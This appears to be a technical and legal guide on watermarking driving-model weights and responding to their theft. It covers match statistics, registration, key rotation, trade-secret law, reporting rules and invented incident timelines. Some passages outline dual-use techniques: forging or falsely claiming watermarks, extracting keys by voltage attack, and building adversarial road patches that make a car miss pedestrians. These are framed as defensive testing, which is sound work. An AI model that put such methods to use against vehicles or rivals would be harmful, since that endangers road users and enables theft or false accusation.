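Suppose an owner has 100 triggers, each with a secret label drawn at random from ten possible answers. An unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each label, so about ten matches would be normal. The suspect model matches 40. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least 40 is:

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 40 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 100. The sum is about 3 in a quadrillion, and a simpler formula gives an upper limit of about 3 in 100 trillion. This is the probability that an unrelated model would match so well. It is not the probability that the accused company is innocent, which also depends on whether the company could have obtained the model and whether anyone made a mistake in the test.

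Choosing the labels at random and in secret ensures that an unrelated model's quirks can't raise its expected score. The calculation fails if the rival's model learned the labels without being copied from the owner's. The rival might have bought the marked images from a data company that the owner had sold them to, or both companies might have started from the same marked base model. *ArmSSL* (2026) finds that a mark in a pre-trained image network can persist in models that others build on it. Such a mark would prove only that two products share a base, which is no offence if the licence allows it.

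Duplicate triggers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 100 triggers are ten similar versions of each of ten images, with one label per image, 40 matches may amount to only four independent successes out of ten. An unrelated model would do at least that well about 1.3% of the time.

Natural fingerprints are more vulnerable to false matches because nobody chose the answers at random. Two models trained on the same public images tend to make the same mistakes, especially where the labels are wrong. If independently developed models with a common base shared 35% of the odd errors in the owner's model instead of 10%, 40 or more matches would occur about 17% of the time, which is too often to support an accusation.

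The best remedy is to measure the match rate in models known to be independent, including some that share the suspect's base and public data. A small comparison group gives only modest assurance. If none of 30 independent models triggers a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. *RandMark* (2026) derives a theoretical upper limit on the probability of a false match for its own watermark in general-purpose image networks. An owner relying on such a limit still has to check whether its assumptions fit the case.

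### How false claims arise

A dishonest company can run someone else's model on arbitrary images, record the answers and present the pairs as its own secret triggers, all of which will match perfectly. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with access to the weights can also claim a natural fingerprint, because it has no link to a particular owner.

Codes in the weights can also be forged. With the 75% threshold for a 128-bit code, a random code matches an unrelated model about once in 160 million tries, which a computer can run quickly. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) makes forgery harder by using a hash of a secret key both as the code and to select the weights that carry it, so a forger can't simply pick weights that fit. Its marks remained fully readable after fine-tuning. A registered date is still the simplest defence, because a forger who needs to see the victim's model first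 will always have a later date.

Shao and colleagues show that registration alone does not prevent false accusations, because a dishonest developer can register unusually easy images. Any good model will classify these correctly and with high confidence, so the outputs of independent models will resemble those of the developer's model. On a set of dog photographs, using easy images reduced the measured difference between the developer's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies differed by 0.108 on average, so the independent models appeared more similar to the developer's model than the copies did.

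They fix this by adjusting the test images until the owner's model produces a particular registered signature. Easy images no longer help, because the suspect model has to reproduce that signature, not just agree with the owner's model. In their experiments, this method identified all the copies and flagged no independent models as copies.

### What to register before a dispute

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) recommends that owners commit to their triggers and labels before they deploy a model. The owner hashes the secret material and has a trusted authority or a public ledger record the hash and the date. The hash reveals nothing useful, but if the owner later discloses the material, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The owner should include a long random number in the material before hashing it, so that nobody can discover the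 contents by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

For each release, the owner should register:

- the hash of the model file, and of each version it delivered to a partner
- the triggers and labels, or the code and its position in the weights
- the list that links each mark to its recipient
- the exact test, including the expected chance rate, the threshold and the software version
- the results for independent models

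An owner is wise to register several separate sets of triggers, because a rival can train its model to ignore any set the owner reveals in a dispute. Also registering the test prevents the owner from trying many thresholds and reporting only the one that produces a match.

Registration also helps if a thief adds a second mark and claims to be the owner. The thief's version contains both marks, while the original owner's registered version contains only one. In the procedure Shao and colleagues describe, a neutral verifier compares the dates first and rejects the later claim.

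### Whether a court would accept a mark

The courts in the Waymo, Apple, Tesla and Valeo cases dealt with copied files, access records and source code, not with watermarks in trained models. Shao and colleagues write that there are no mature legal provisions yet for the neutral verifier their procedure needs. An owner should therefore expect the other side to challenge a watermark offered as evidence, and should ask lawyers in the relevant country about recent rulings.

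*Robust and Stealthy White-Box Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* argues that marks in the weights are better evidence than triggers. With triggers, a rival can object that the owner chose unusual inputs to get the desired result, and the owner can suspect the rival of altering its model's answers during the test. A code in the weights doesn't depend on the chosen inputs or the model's answers, and another expert can extract it again. However, the owner can answer the rival's objection by registering the triggers in advance, and a neutral laboratory can run the model to prevent tampering. A trigger test may also persuade a judge to order the access to the weights needed to extract a code.

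A match is more convincing if the owner can also explain how the model leaked. If the mark is from the version sent to one supplier in March, and that supplier's log shows an unapproved export in April, each piece of evidence makes an innocent explanation of the other less likely.

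## Responding to a theft

A developer with good reason to suspect a theft has to act before it knows everything, because logs expire, a suspect may delete files, and the shortest reporting deadline is 24 hours. The developer should therefore decide in advance who does what. The time limits below are suggestions, counted from the first credible report.

| Step | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the thief took, and in which form | Incident lead, with the model team | First answer in 4 hours, firm answer in 3 days |
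| Preserve evidence | Forensic specialist, directed by a lawyer | 4 hours |
| Cut off access | Access team | 1 hour, or at once if the copying continues |
| Replace keys | Key-management team | Plan in 1 day, new keys with the next release |
| Warn partners | Contract managers | 1 day |
| Assess safety | Safety lead | Start in 1 day, first results in 1 week |
| Choose legal action | Chief lawyer | 2 days for urgent court applications |
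| Report to authorities and investors | Compliance officer | From 24 hours, depending on the rule |
| Review | Someone outside the response team | 6 weeks |

Several steps have to happen at the same time, and the safety work in particular should not wait for the lawyers. The incident lead also needs the authority to close accounts and hold back a release at any hour without a director's permission.

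### What the thief has

Most later decisions depend on the form of the stolen copy. The model team can identify the form by comparing file names, sizes and hashes in the logs with the inventory. If the thief has an encrypted compiled model but no key, the weights are still secret and the urgent task is to protect the key. Theft of the original weights causes the greatest commercial loss, but a readable compiled model is just as useful for rehearsing attacks.

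The team should also find out whether the thief took a key that signs updates, which would be more urgent because the thief could send altered software to the cars. Oesch and colleagues warn of attackers who make a model slightly worse in a way that only shows under specific conditions. If a signing key may have leaked, the vehicle maker should immediately check the model's hash in a sample of cars.

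A forensic specialist should copy the logs, devices and cloud records before anyone examines them, because opening files on the suspect's laptop changes their access dates. The specialist should then record a hash of each copy and everyone who handles it. The company also has to suspend its automatic deletion. In 2021 the US International Trade Commission banned imports of some of SK Innovation's car batteries for ten years. It had ruled for SK's rival LG by default because SK had destroyed evidence in their trade secret dispute.

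Cutting off access means closing the suspect's accounts and cancelling any machine credentials they could have copied. If the copying is over, the access team can take a few minutes to save the active sessions first.

### Replacing keys and warning partners

Containment can stop further copying, protect unreleased models, and make a stolen copy legally risky to use, but it cannot make stolen weights secret again. Nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy, and replacing an encryption key does not protect a file that someone has already decrypted.

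| Leaked secret | Replacement | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model key for one release | New key for the next release | All weights that the old key opens |
| Device key of one car | New credentials, or a block if the unit is no longer in a car | Everything the server has already sent to that unit |
| Permanent key for the fleet | Separate keys for each car, if the hardware allows it | Every release encrypted with the old key |
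| Key that signs updates | New signing key, with the old one revoked in every car | Cars that have not yet received the revocation |

The developer has to identify and block any computer the attacker controls before the server distributes a new model key. If the server wraps the new key for that computer, the attacker gets it too. The developer must also never send a new key protected only by the leaked one.

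A new key also protects the model only until an attacker exploits the flaw again. Suppose a developer publishes a release every 13 weeks and an attacker needs two weeks to extract each new key from another computer. Each release then stays secret for 2 of the 13 weeks it is current, or 15% of the time. A fix that made extraction take ten weeks would increase this to 77%. If no fix is possible, the developer should still change the key, but it should plan for the next compiled model to leak too.

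Partners need to know which version of the model leaked, whether their own keys or accounts are affected, and what they should do by when. The chip maker needs an early warning if the attack worked on its hardware, since other vehicle makers may use the same chip. The first message should leave out the suspect's name because the suspicion may be wrong, and the news could reach the suspect before the lawyers have secured the evidence.

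### Assessing safety

After a theft, the cars still drive as well in ordinary traffic as they did before, but someone may now be trying thousands of adversarial patterns on an exact copy of the model. The developer will rarely learn whether this is happening, so it should assume that it is.

Oesch and colleagues propose a test for fleets in which cars run different models: extract one or several, build attacks on them, and measure how well these work on devices the attacker has not seen. The same idea works for a fleet with a single model. A test team gets exactly what the thief has, plus publicly available attack software, and proceeds as follows:

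1. It chooses the errors that could cause a crash, such as missing a pedestrian or leaving the lane.
2. It builds attacks on the stolen version, using things a stranger could place on a road, such as printed patches or false markings.
3. It runs the best attacks in simulation through the complete driving software, because hand-written rules may block a wrong output from the network.
4. It repeats the most dangerous ones on a closed track, at different speeds and in different light.
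5. It repeats the same scenes with no pattern and with a random pattern of the same size, to see how much the stolen model helped.

The team should judge the result by the best attack, since the attacker will use that one. Suppose the team builds 200 patterns, and one makes the car miss a dummy pedestrian in 30 of 50 runs while the other 199 do nothing. The best pattern works 60% of the time, although the average success rate is only 0.3%. As with fault tests, a lack of successes is limited evidence, because an attack that fails in all of 300 runs could still have a true success rate of about 1%.

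| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| No pattern does better than a random one | Leave the model in use and repeat the test when new attack methods appear |
| A pattern works only in simulation, or from one exact position | Train the next release against it |
| A pattern works on the track, but another sensor contradicts the camera | Add a check, for example slowing down when radar and camera disagree |
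| A pattern reliably causes a dangerous manoeuvre and no check catches it | Restrict the function until a corrected version passes |

Restricting a function can also be dangerous. Emergency braking prevents crashes every day, and switching it off because of an attack that nobody has used could injure more people than it protects. The safety lead should look for the narrowest restriction that removes the risk. If a pattern can pull the car out of its lane, this might mean disabling hands-free steering but leaving emergency braking on.

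A new check is usually quicker to release than a retrained model, which has to go through all the normal safety tests. Attacks can carry over between closely related versions, so the team also has to test the retrained model against the old attacks and then build new ones.

### Whether there is a trade secret to defend

In court, the developer first has to show that it had a trade secret when the theft happened. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Federal judges in the western United States give criminal juries much the same test, following the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*.

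To claim trade secret protection, a company must have taken reasonable measures to protect the model before the theft. It should keep a dated file for each release that records who had access, the encryption settings, the confidentiality agreements and any audit results. Measures can be reasonable even if a theft succeeds. But in the fictional inventory, the unencrypted copies on eleven engineers' workstations, with no deletion date, would give a defendant an easy argument that the measures were inadequate.

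US trade secret law excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means", so someone who extracts the weights from a lawfully bought driving computer may not have misappropriated a trade secret, unless a contract forbade it. Copyright law and the rules against bypassing technical locks may still apply, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Once a key is public, a rival can also argue that the compiled model has become easy to obtain. The original weights, training data and training methods can remain trade secrets, provided nobody can work them out from the compiled model.

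A model key may not count as a trade secret. WilmerHale reports that in August 2025 a US appeals court held that passwords are not trade secrets, in a case where one employee had emailed another a spreadsheet of passwords for dozens of company systems. A model key differs from a login password, but a court might well treat it the same way, since it too is valuable for what it opens. A developer's claim should therefore name the weights as the secret.

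### Legal routes

The table compares the main routes. They can be combined, and the choice depends mostly on whether the secret can still be saved.

| Route | What the developer has to show | What it can get | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act | A trade secret, and someone who acquired, disclosed or used it improperly | Court orders, damages | Slow, apart from urgent orders |
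| Seizure under the same act | In addition, that an ordinary order would fail | Federal officers take the device without warning | Courts rarely allow it |
| Complaint to the US International Trade Commission | Misappropriation, imports, and actual or threatened substantial injury to a US industry | A ban on importing the products | No damages |
| Suit under the EU trade secrets directive | A trade secret, and unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure | Court orders, recall or destruction of goods, damages | Rules of evidence differ by country |
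| Criminal referral | In the US, intent and knowledge, beyond reasonable doubt | Searches, arrest, punishment | Prosecutors control the case |

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, the owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft, or should have with reasonable diligence. A court can award the owner's losses plus anything more the thief gained, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so $50 million in damages could become $150 million. The law also covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if part of the conduct took place in the United States.

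A rival does not escape liability just by retraining the stolen model. In the Valeo case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that misappropriation includes using a secret as a starting point, or to learn which pitfalls to avoid. The developer still needs evidence of copying or use. The court also noted that California courts reject the theory that an engineer who does similar work for a new employer will inevitably disclose old secrets. A court order cannot stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

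Liability for using a stolen secret depends partly on whether the user knew, or had reason to know, where it came from. A letter setting out the facts to the engineer's new employer makes it hard for the employer to claim ignorance later. The letter should be accurate, since a court can make a company that sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees.

Seizure is available only under strict conditions, though it looks attractive for a model that fits on a small drive. The developer must show that the person targeted has the material, that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, and that the person would hide or destroy the material if warned. The developer must also not have publicised the request. If the court agrees, federal officers carry out the seizure, and the developer may not take part. The court keeps the storage device offline and holds a hearing within seven days,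 at which the developer must prove its case. The developer is liable for damage if the seizure was wrongful.

IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress a defendant's computer skills and ability to spread or destroy evidence. Nearly every engineer who can open a model's weights has those skills, so a developer would need more specific evidence, such as proof that the engineer has already wiped a device. Mintz's *DTSA and Ex Parte Seizure* (2017) describes an early case in which the court refused a seizure and instead ordered that the devices be preserved. Orrick's *Courts Still Heavily Favor Rule 65 TROs Over DTSA Ex Parte Seizures* (2017) reports that judges preferred ordinary restraining orders unless it was clear that the defendant would disobey one. In a model theft case, a restraining order can also require the engineer to open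 a personal cloud account, whereas officers who seize a laptop may not reach the copy stored in that account.

An import complaint makes sense when a foreign rival sells cars or driving computers that contain the stolen model, even if the theft happened abroad. The developer has to prove injury or a threat of injury to an industry in the United States, which is difficult if the developer does little business there. An investigation commonly takes more than a year.

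EU Directive 2016/943 has a similar test for a trade secret, including reasonable steps to protect it. It covers goods whose design or functioning "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully acquired secret, which could include a car with a copied driving model. National law sets the time limit for suing, which cannot exceed six years. The owner may find it harder than in the United States to obtain a rival's internal documents before trial, so watermarks and the developer's own logs are more important as evidence.

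Police can search homes and seize devices, as they did in the Valeo case. But a developer that involves them gives up control of the case, because prosecutors may take years, keep the evidence meanwhile and drop charges for their own reasons. An American prosecutor has to prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Under the U.S. Code, giving the secret to US prosecutors does not by itself waive trade secret protection. Developers should ask in each country how the court will keep the weights out of the public file.

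### Reporting duties

None of the three main reporting rules mentions driving models, so the duty to report a theft depends on whose systems the thief used and how much harm it could do.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle maker | Results of monitoring for attacks on its vehicle types | At least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant" |
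| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including vehicle and parts manufacturing | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
| US securities rules, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | Companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |

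UNECE's Regulation 155 requires the vehicle maker to deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", but sets no deadline in hours. If the maker's reporting or response is insufficient, the authority can withdraw its cybersecurity certificate. The maker clearly has to report the extraction of a key from a production car. It probably doesn't have to report the copying of weights from a training cluster that never communicates with cars, unless the safety tests show that the copy threatens vehicles on the road. The maker also has to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle type's cybersecurity, which probably include a redesign of key storage but not a routine key change.

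Under NIS2, a breach of confidentiality is an incident. It is significant if it could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others, so the theft of an expensive model can qualify even if every system keeps running. The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the significant incident. The directive may not cover a firm that only writes driving software, because such a firm may not belong to any listed sector. It probably doesn't cover a thief extracting the model from a car they own either, because the company neither operates that car's computer nor provides a service through it at the time. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so the compliance officer should keep a list of the national versions.

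The American rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through information systems that the company owns or uses (Federal Register, 2023). This covers an engineer who copies weights from the training cluster and a thief who breaks into a cloud service that the company rents. Theft from a privately owned car is less clear, because the company does not own the car but may "use" its computer to collect recordings. The rule does not cover someone who builds a surrogate by filming a car from the next lane, because that person touches none of the company's systems.

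The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. Gerding (2024), then a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists factors to consider in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, including possible litigation and harm to competitiveness, reputation and customer relationships. Gerding advises companies to report incidents that are immaterial, or whose materiality is undecided, under another heading, such as Item 8.01. If the company knows that the theft is material but has not yet determined its impact, it files anyway and adds the impact later.

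A pending lawsuit does not extend the SEC's disclosure deadline. Only the US Attorney General can approve a delay, on grounds of national security or public safety, and requesting one does not pause the deadline, according to SEC guidance that PwC reproduces. A developer planning a surprise seizure therefore has to apply to the court quickly, and its SEC filing should not mention the application.

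Item 1.05 may change. The *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asked the SEC to repeal it. None of the pending SEC proposals that Haughey (2026) summarised in *Securities Alert* in September was specifically about this item, but the agency expected to propose wider changes to company disclosure.

Two other duties can apply even when these three do not. If the thief also took recordings of identifiable people, data-protection law may require a separate notice. If the safety tests reveal a safety defect, recall law applies. In the United States, the manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. A weakness that only an attacker can exploit may still lead to a recall, as in 2015, when Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely.

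### Two cases

In the first of two invented cases, an engineer resigns at nine on a Monday morning to join a competitor. By one o'clock, the logs show that the engineer copied the current model's original weights to a personal cloud account 12 days earlier. In the second case, a stranger publishes the model key for the current release on a Saturday morning and says the key came from a dismantled car.

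| Time since the first report | Engineer's download | Published key |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The access team closes the engineer's accounts, and security staff collect the laptop | The incident lead puts the next release on hold |
| Hour 4 | The forensic specialist has copied the logs, and the file's hash matches the released weights | The key team decrypts the release on an isolated computer, which confirms that the key is real |
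| Hour 8 | A lawyer asks the engineer to preserve the account and grant access; the engineer refuses | The developer asks the stranger how the attack worked |
| Day 1 | The compliance officer sends the NIS2 warning; safety tests start | The chip maker and vehicle makers receive a warning; safety tests start |
| Day 3 | A court orders the engineer not to use, share or delete the file | The stranger explains a voltage attack, and the team repeats it on a spare unit |
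| Day 4 (Thursday or Tuesday) | The company judges the theft material, so its US filing is due the next Wednesday | Lawyers conclude that the car was not a company system and record why |
| Week 2 | A neutral expert finds a second copy on a home computer and removes both | Track tests find a road marking that steers the car out of its lane |
| Week 3 | The new employer confirms in writing that it has received nothing | The vehicle maker disables hands-free steering and informs the authority |
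| Week 6 | Safety tests end without a dangerous result; the review begins | A new release adds a sensor check and a new key, and steering returns |

In the engineer's case, few people have the file, and a court still has power over them. The developer spends the first days gathering evidence and seeking court orders, and says as little in public as the reporting rules allow. Changing the keys in 80,000 cars would not help, because the engineer took an unencrypted file. The neutral expert can remove the known copies, but the developer should still assume that another exists, so the safety tests continue after the court has acted.

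Anyone who has the encrypted file can read the weights with the published key, and no court can make the key secret again. Suing the stranger would be slow and might fail, since the car was theirs to dismantle. It would also end the conversation in which the developer learned how the attack worked. Demands to remove the key can spread it further. When the film industry tried to suppress a leaked HD DVD key in 2007, thousands of people reposted it. The developer gains more from the safety tests and from fixing the weakness before it releases another model. It should also tell owners what it is checking, without promising a result.

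The developer could reverse some of these decisions if the facts were different. If the engineer had posted the weights online, the first case would need the same public safety response as the second. If a competitor had paid the stranger to break into a test car that the developer still owned, a lawsuit would make much more sense.

### Finding a rival's material in one's own code

Sometimes the company discovers that it may hold material stolen from someone else. An engineer may find a competitor's ownership notice in a source file, or a model in the training system may have no record of origin. The person who finds it should stop reading, leave the file where it is and call the legal department. Forwarding it to colleagues for an opinion would expose more people to the material.

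Outside lawyers then preserve the evidence and find out who brought the material in, who has seen it, and which code and models depend on it. The company cuts off access for the employee who brought it in and stops shipping affected versions where it can do so safely. Abruptly removing versions that are already in cars may be dangerous, so the safety lead has to approve the timing.

The people who remove the material should never have seen it before. According to Valeo, the NVIDIA engineer who supervised the removal of Moniruzzaman's code had learned about Valeo's code from him. A better arrangement is a clean room with two groups. The first group, which may have seen the old code, writes only a functional description, such as "detect a kerb within two metres", and a lawyer removes anything that reveals the rival's solution. The second group, which has seen neither company's disputed files,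 writes the replacement from that description. When the second group retrains a contaminated model, it should not use the old model's outputs as labels, because they would pass on what that model learned from the stolen material.

The company also has to decide whether to tell the owner. Even if the company received the material by accident, American law can treat using or disclosing it as misappropriation if the company first learned what it was and how it arrived before materially changing its position. Staying silent therefore becomes riskier with every release that contains the material. Telling the owner may provoke a lawsuit, but it lets the two companies agree on a neutral expert before either becomes less willing to compromise. In most cases the company should write to the owner once its lawyers have secured the evidence, which should take days, not months.

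### Practising the response

The incident lead can run a simulated theft twice a year and time each step, because the time limits are guesses until they are tested. One exercise should start on a Friday evening with the head of key management on holiday, because companies often find that only one person can replace a key.

Teams should test the response plan in practice as well as discuss it. The team that manages cryptographic keys should change them on a small test fleet and see how many cars fail to reconnect. The access team should close a volunteer's accounts and check whether any login still works an hour later. The forensic specialist should try to reconstruct one file access from 20 months ago, because that was the gap between the earliest alleged copying and the last working day in the Apple case against Wang. The safety team can build one attack on the current model each year, which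 also gives it tested tools to use after a real theft.

Some exercises should end with an innocent explanation, such as an export that an engineer's manager had approved by email. Teams that practise only cases in which the suspect is guilty may learn to accuse people too early.
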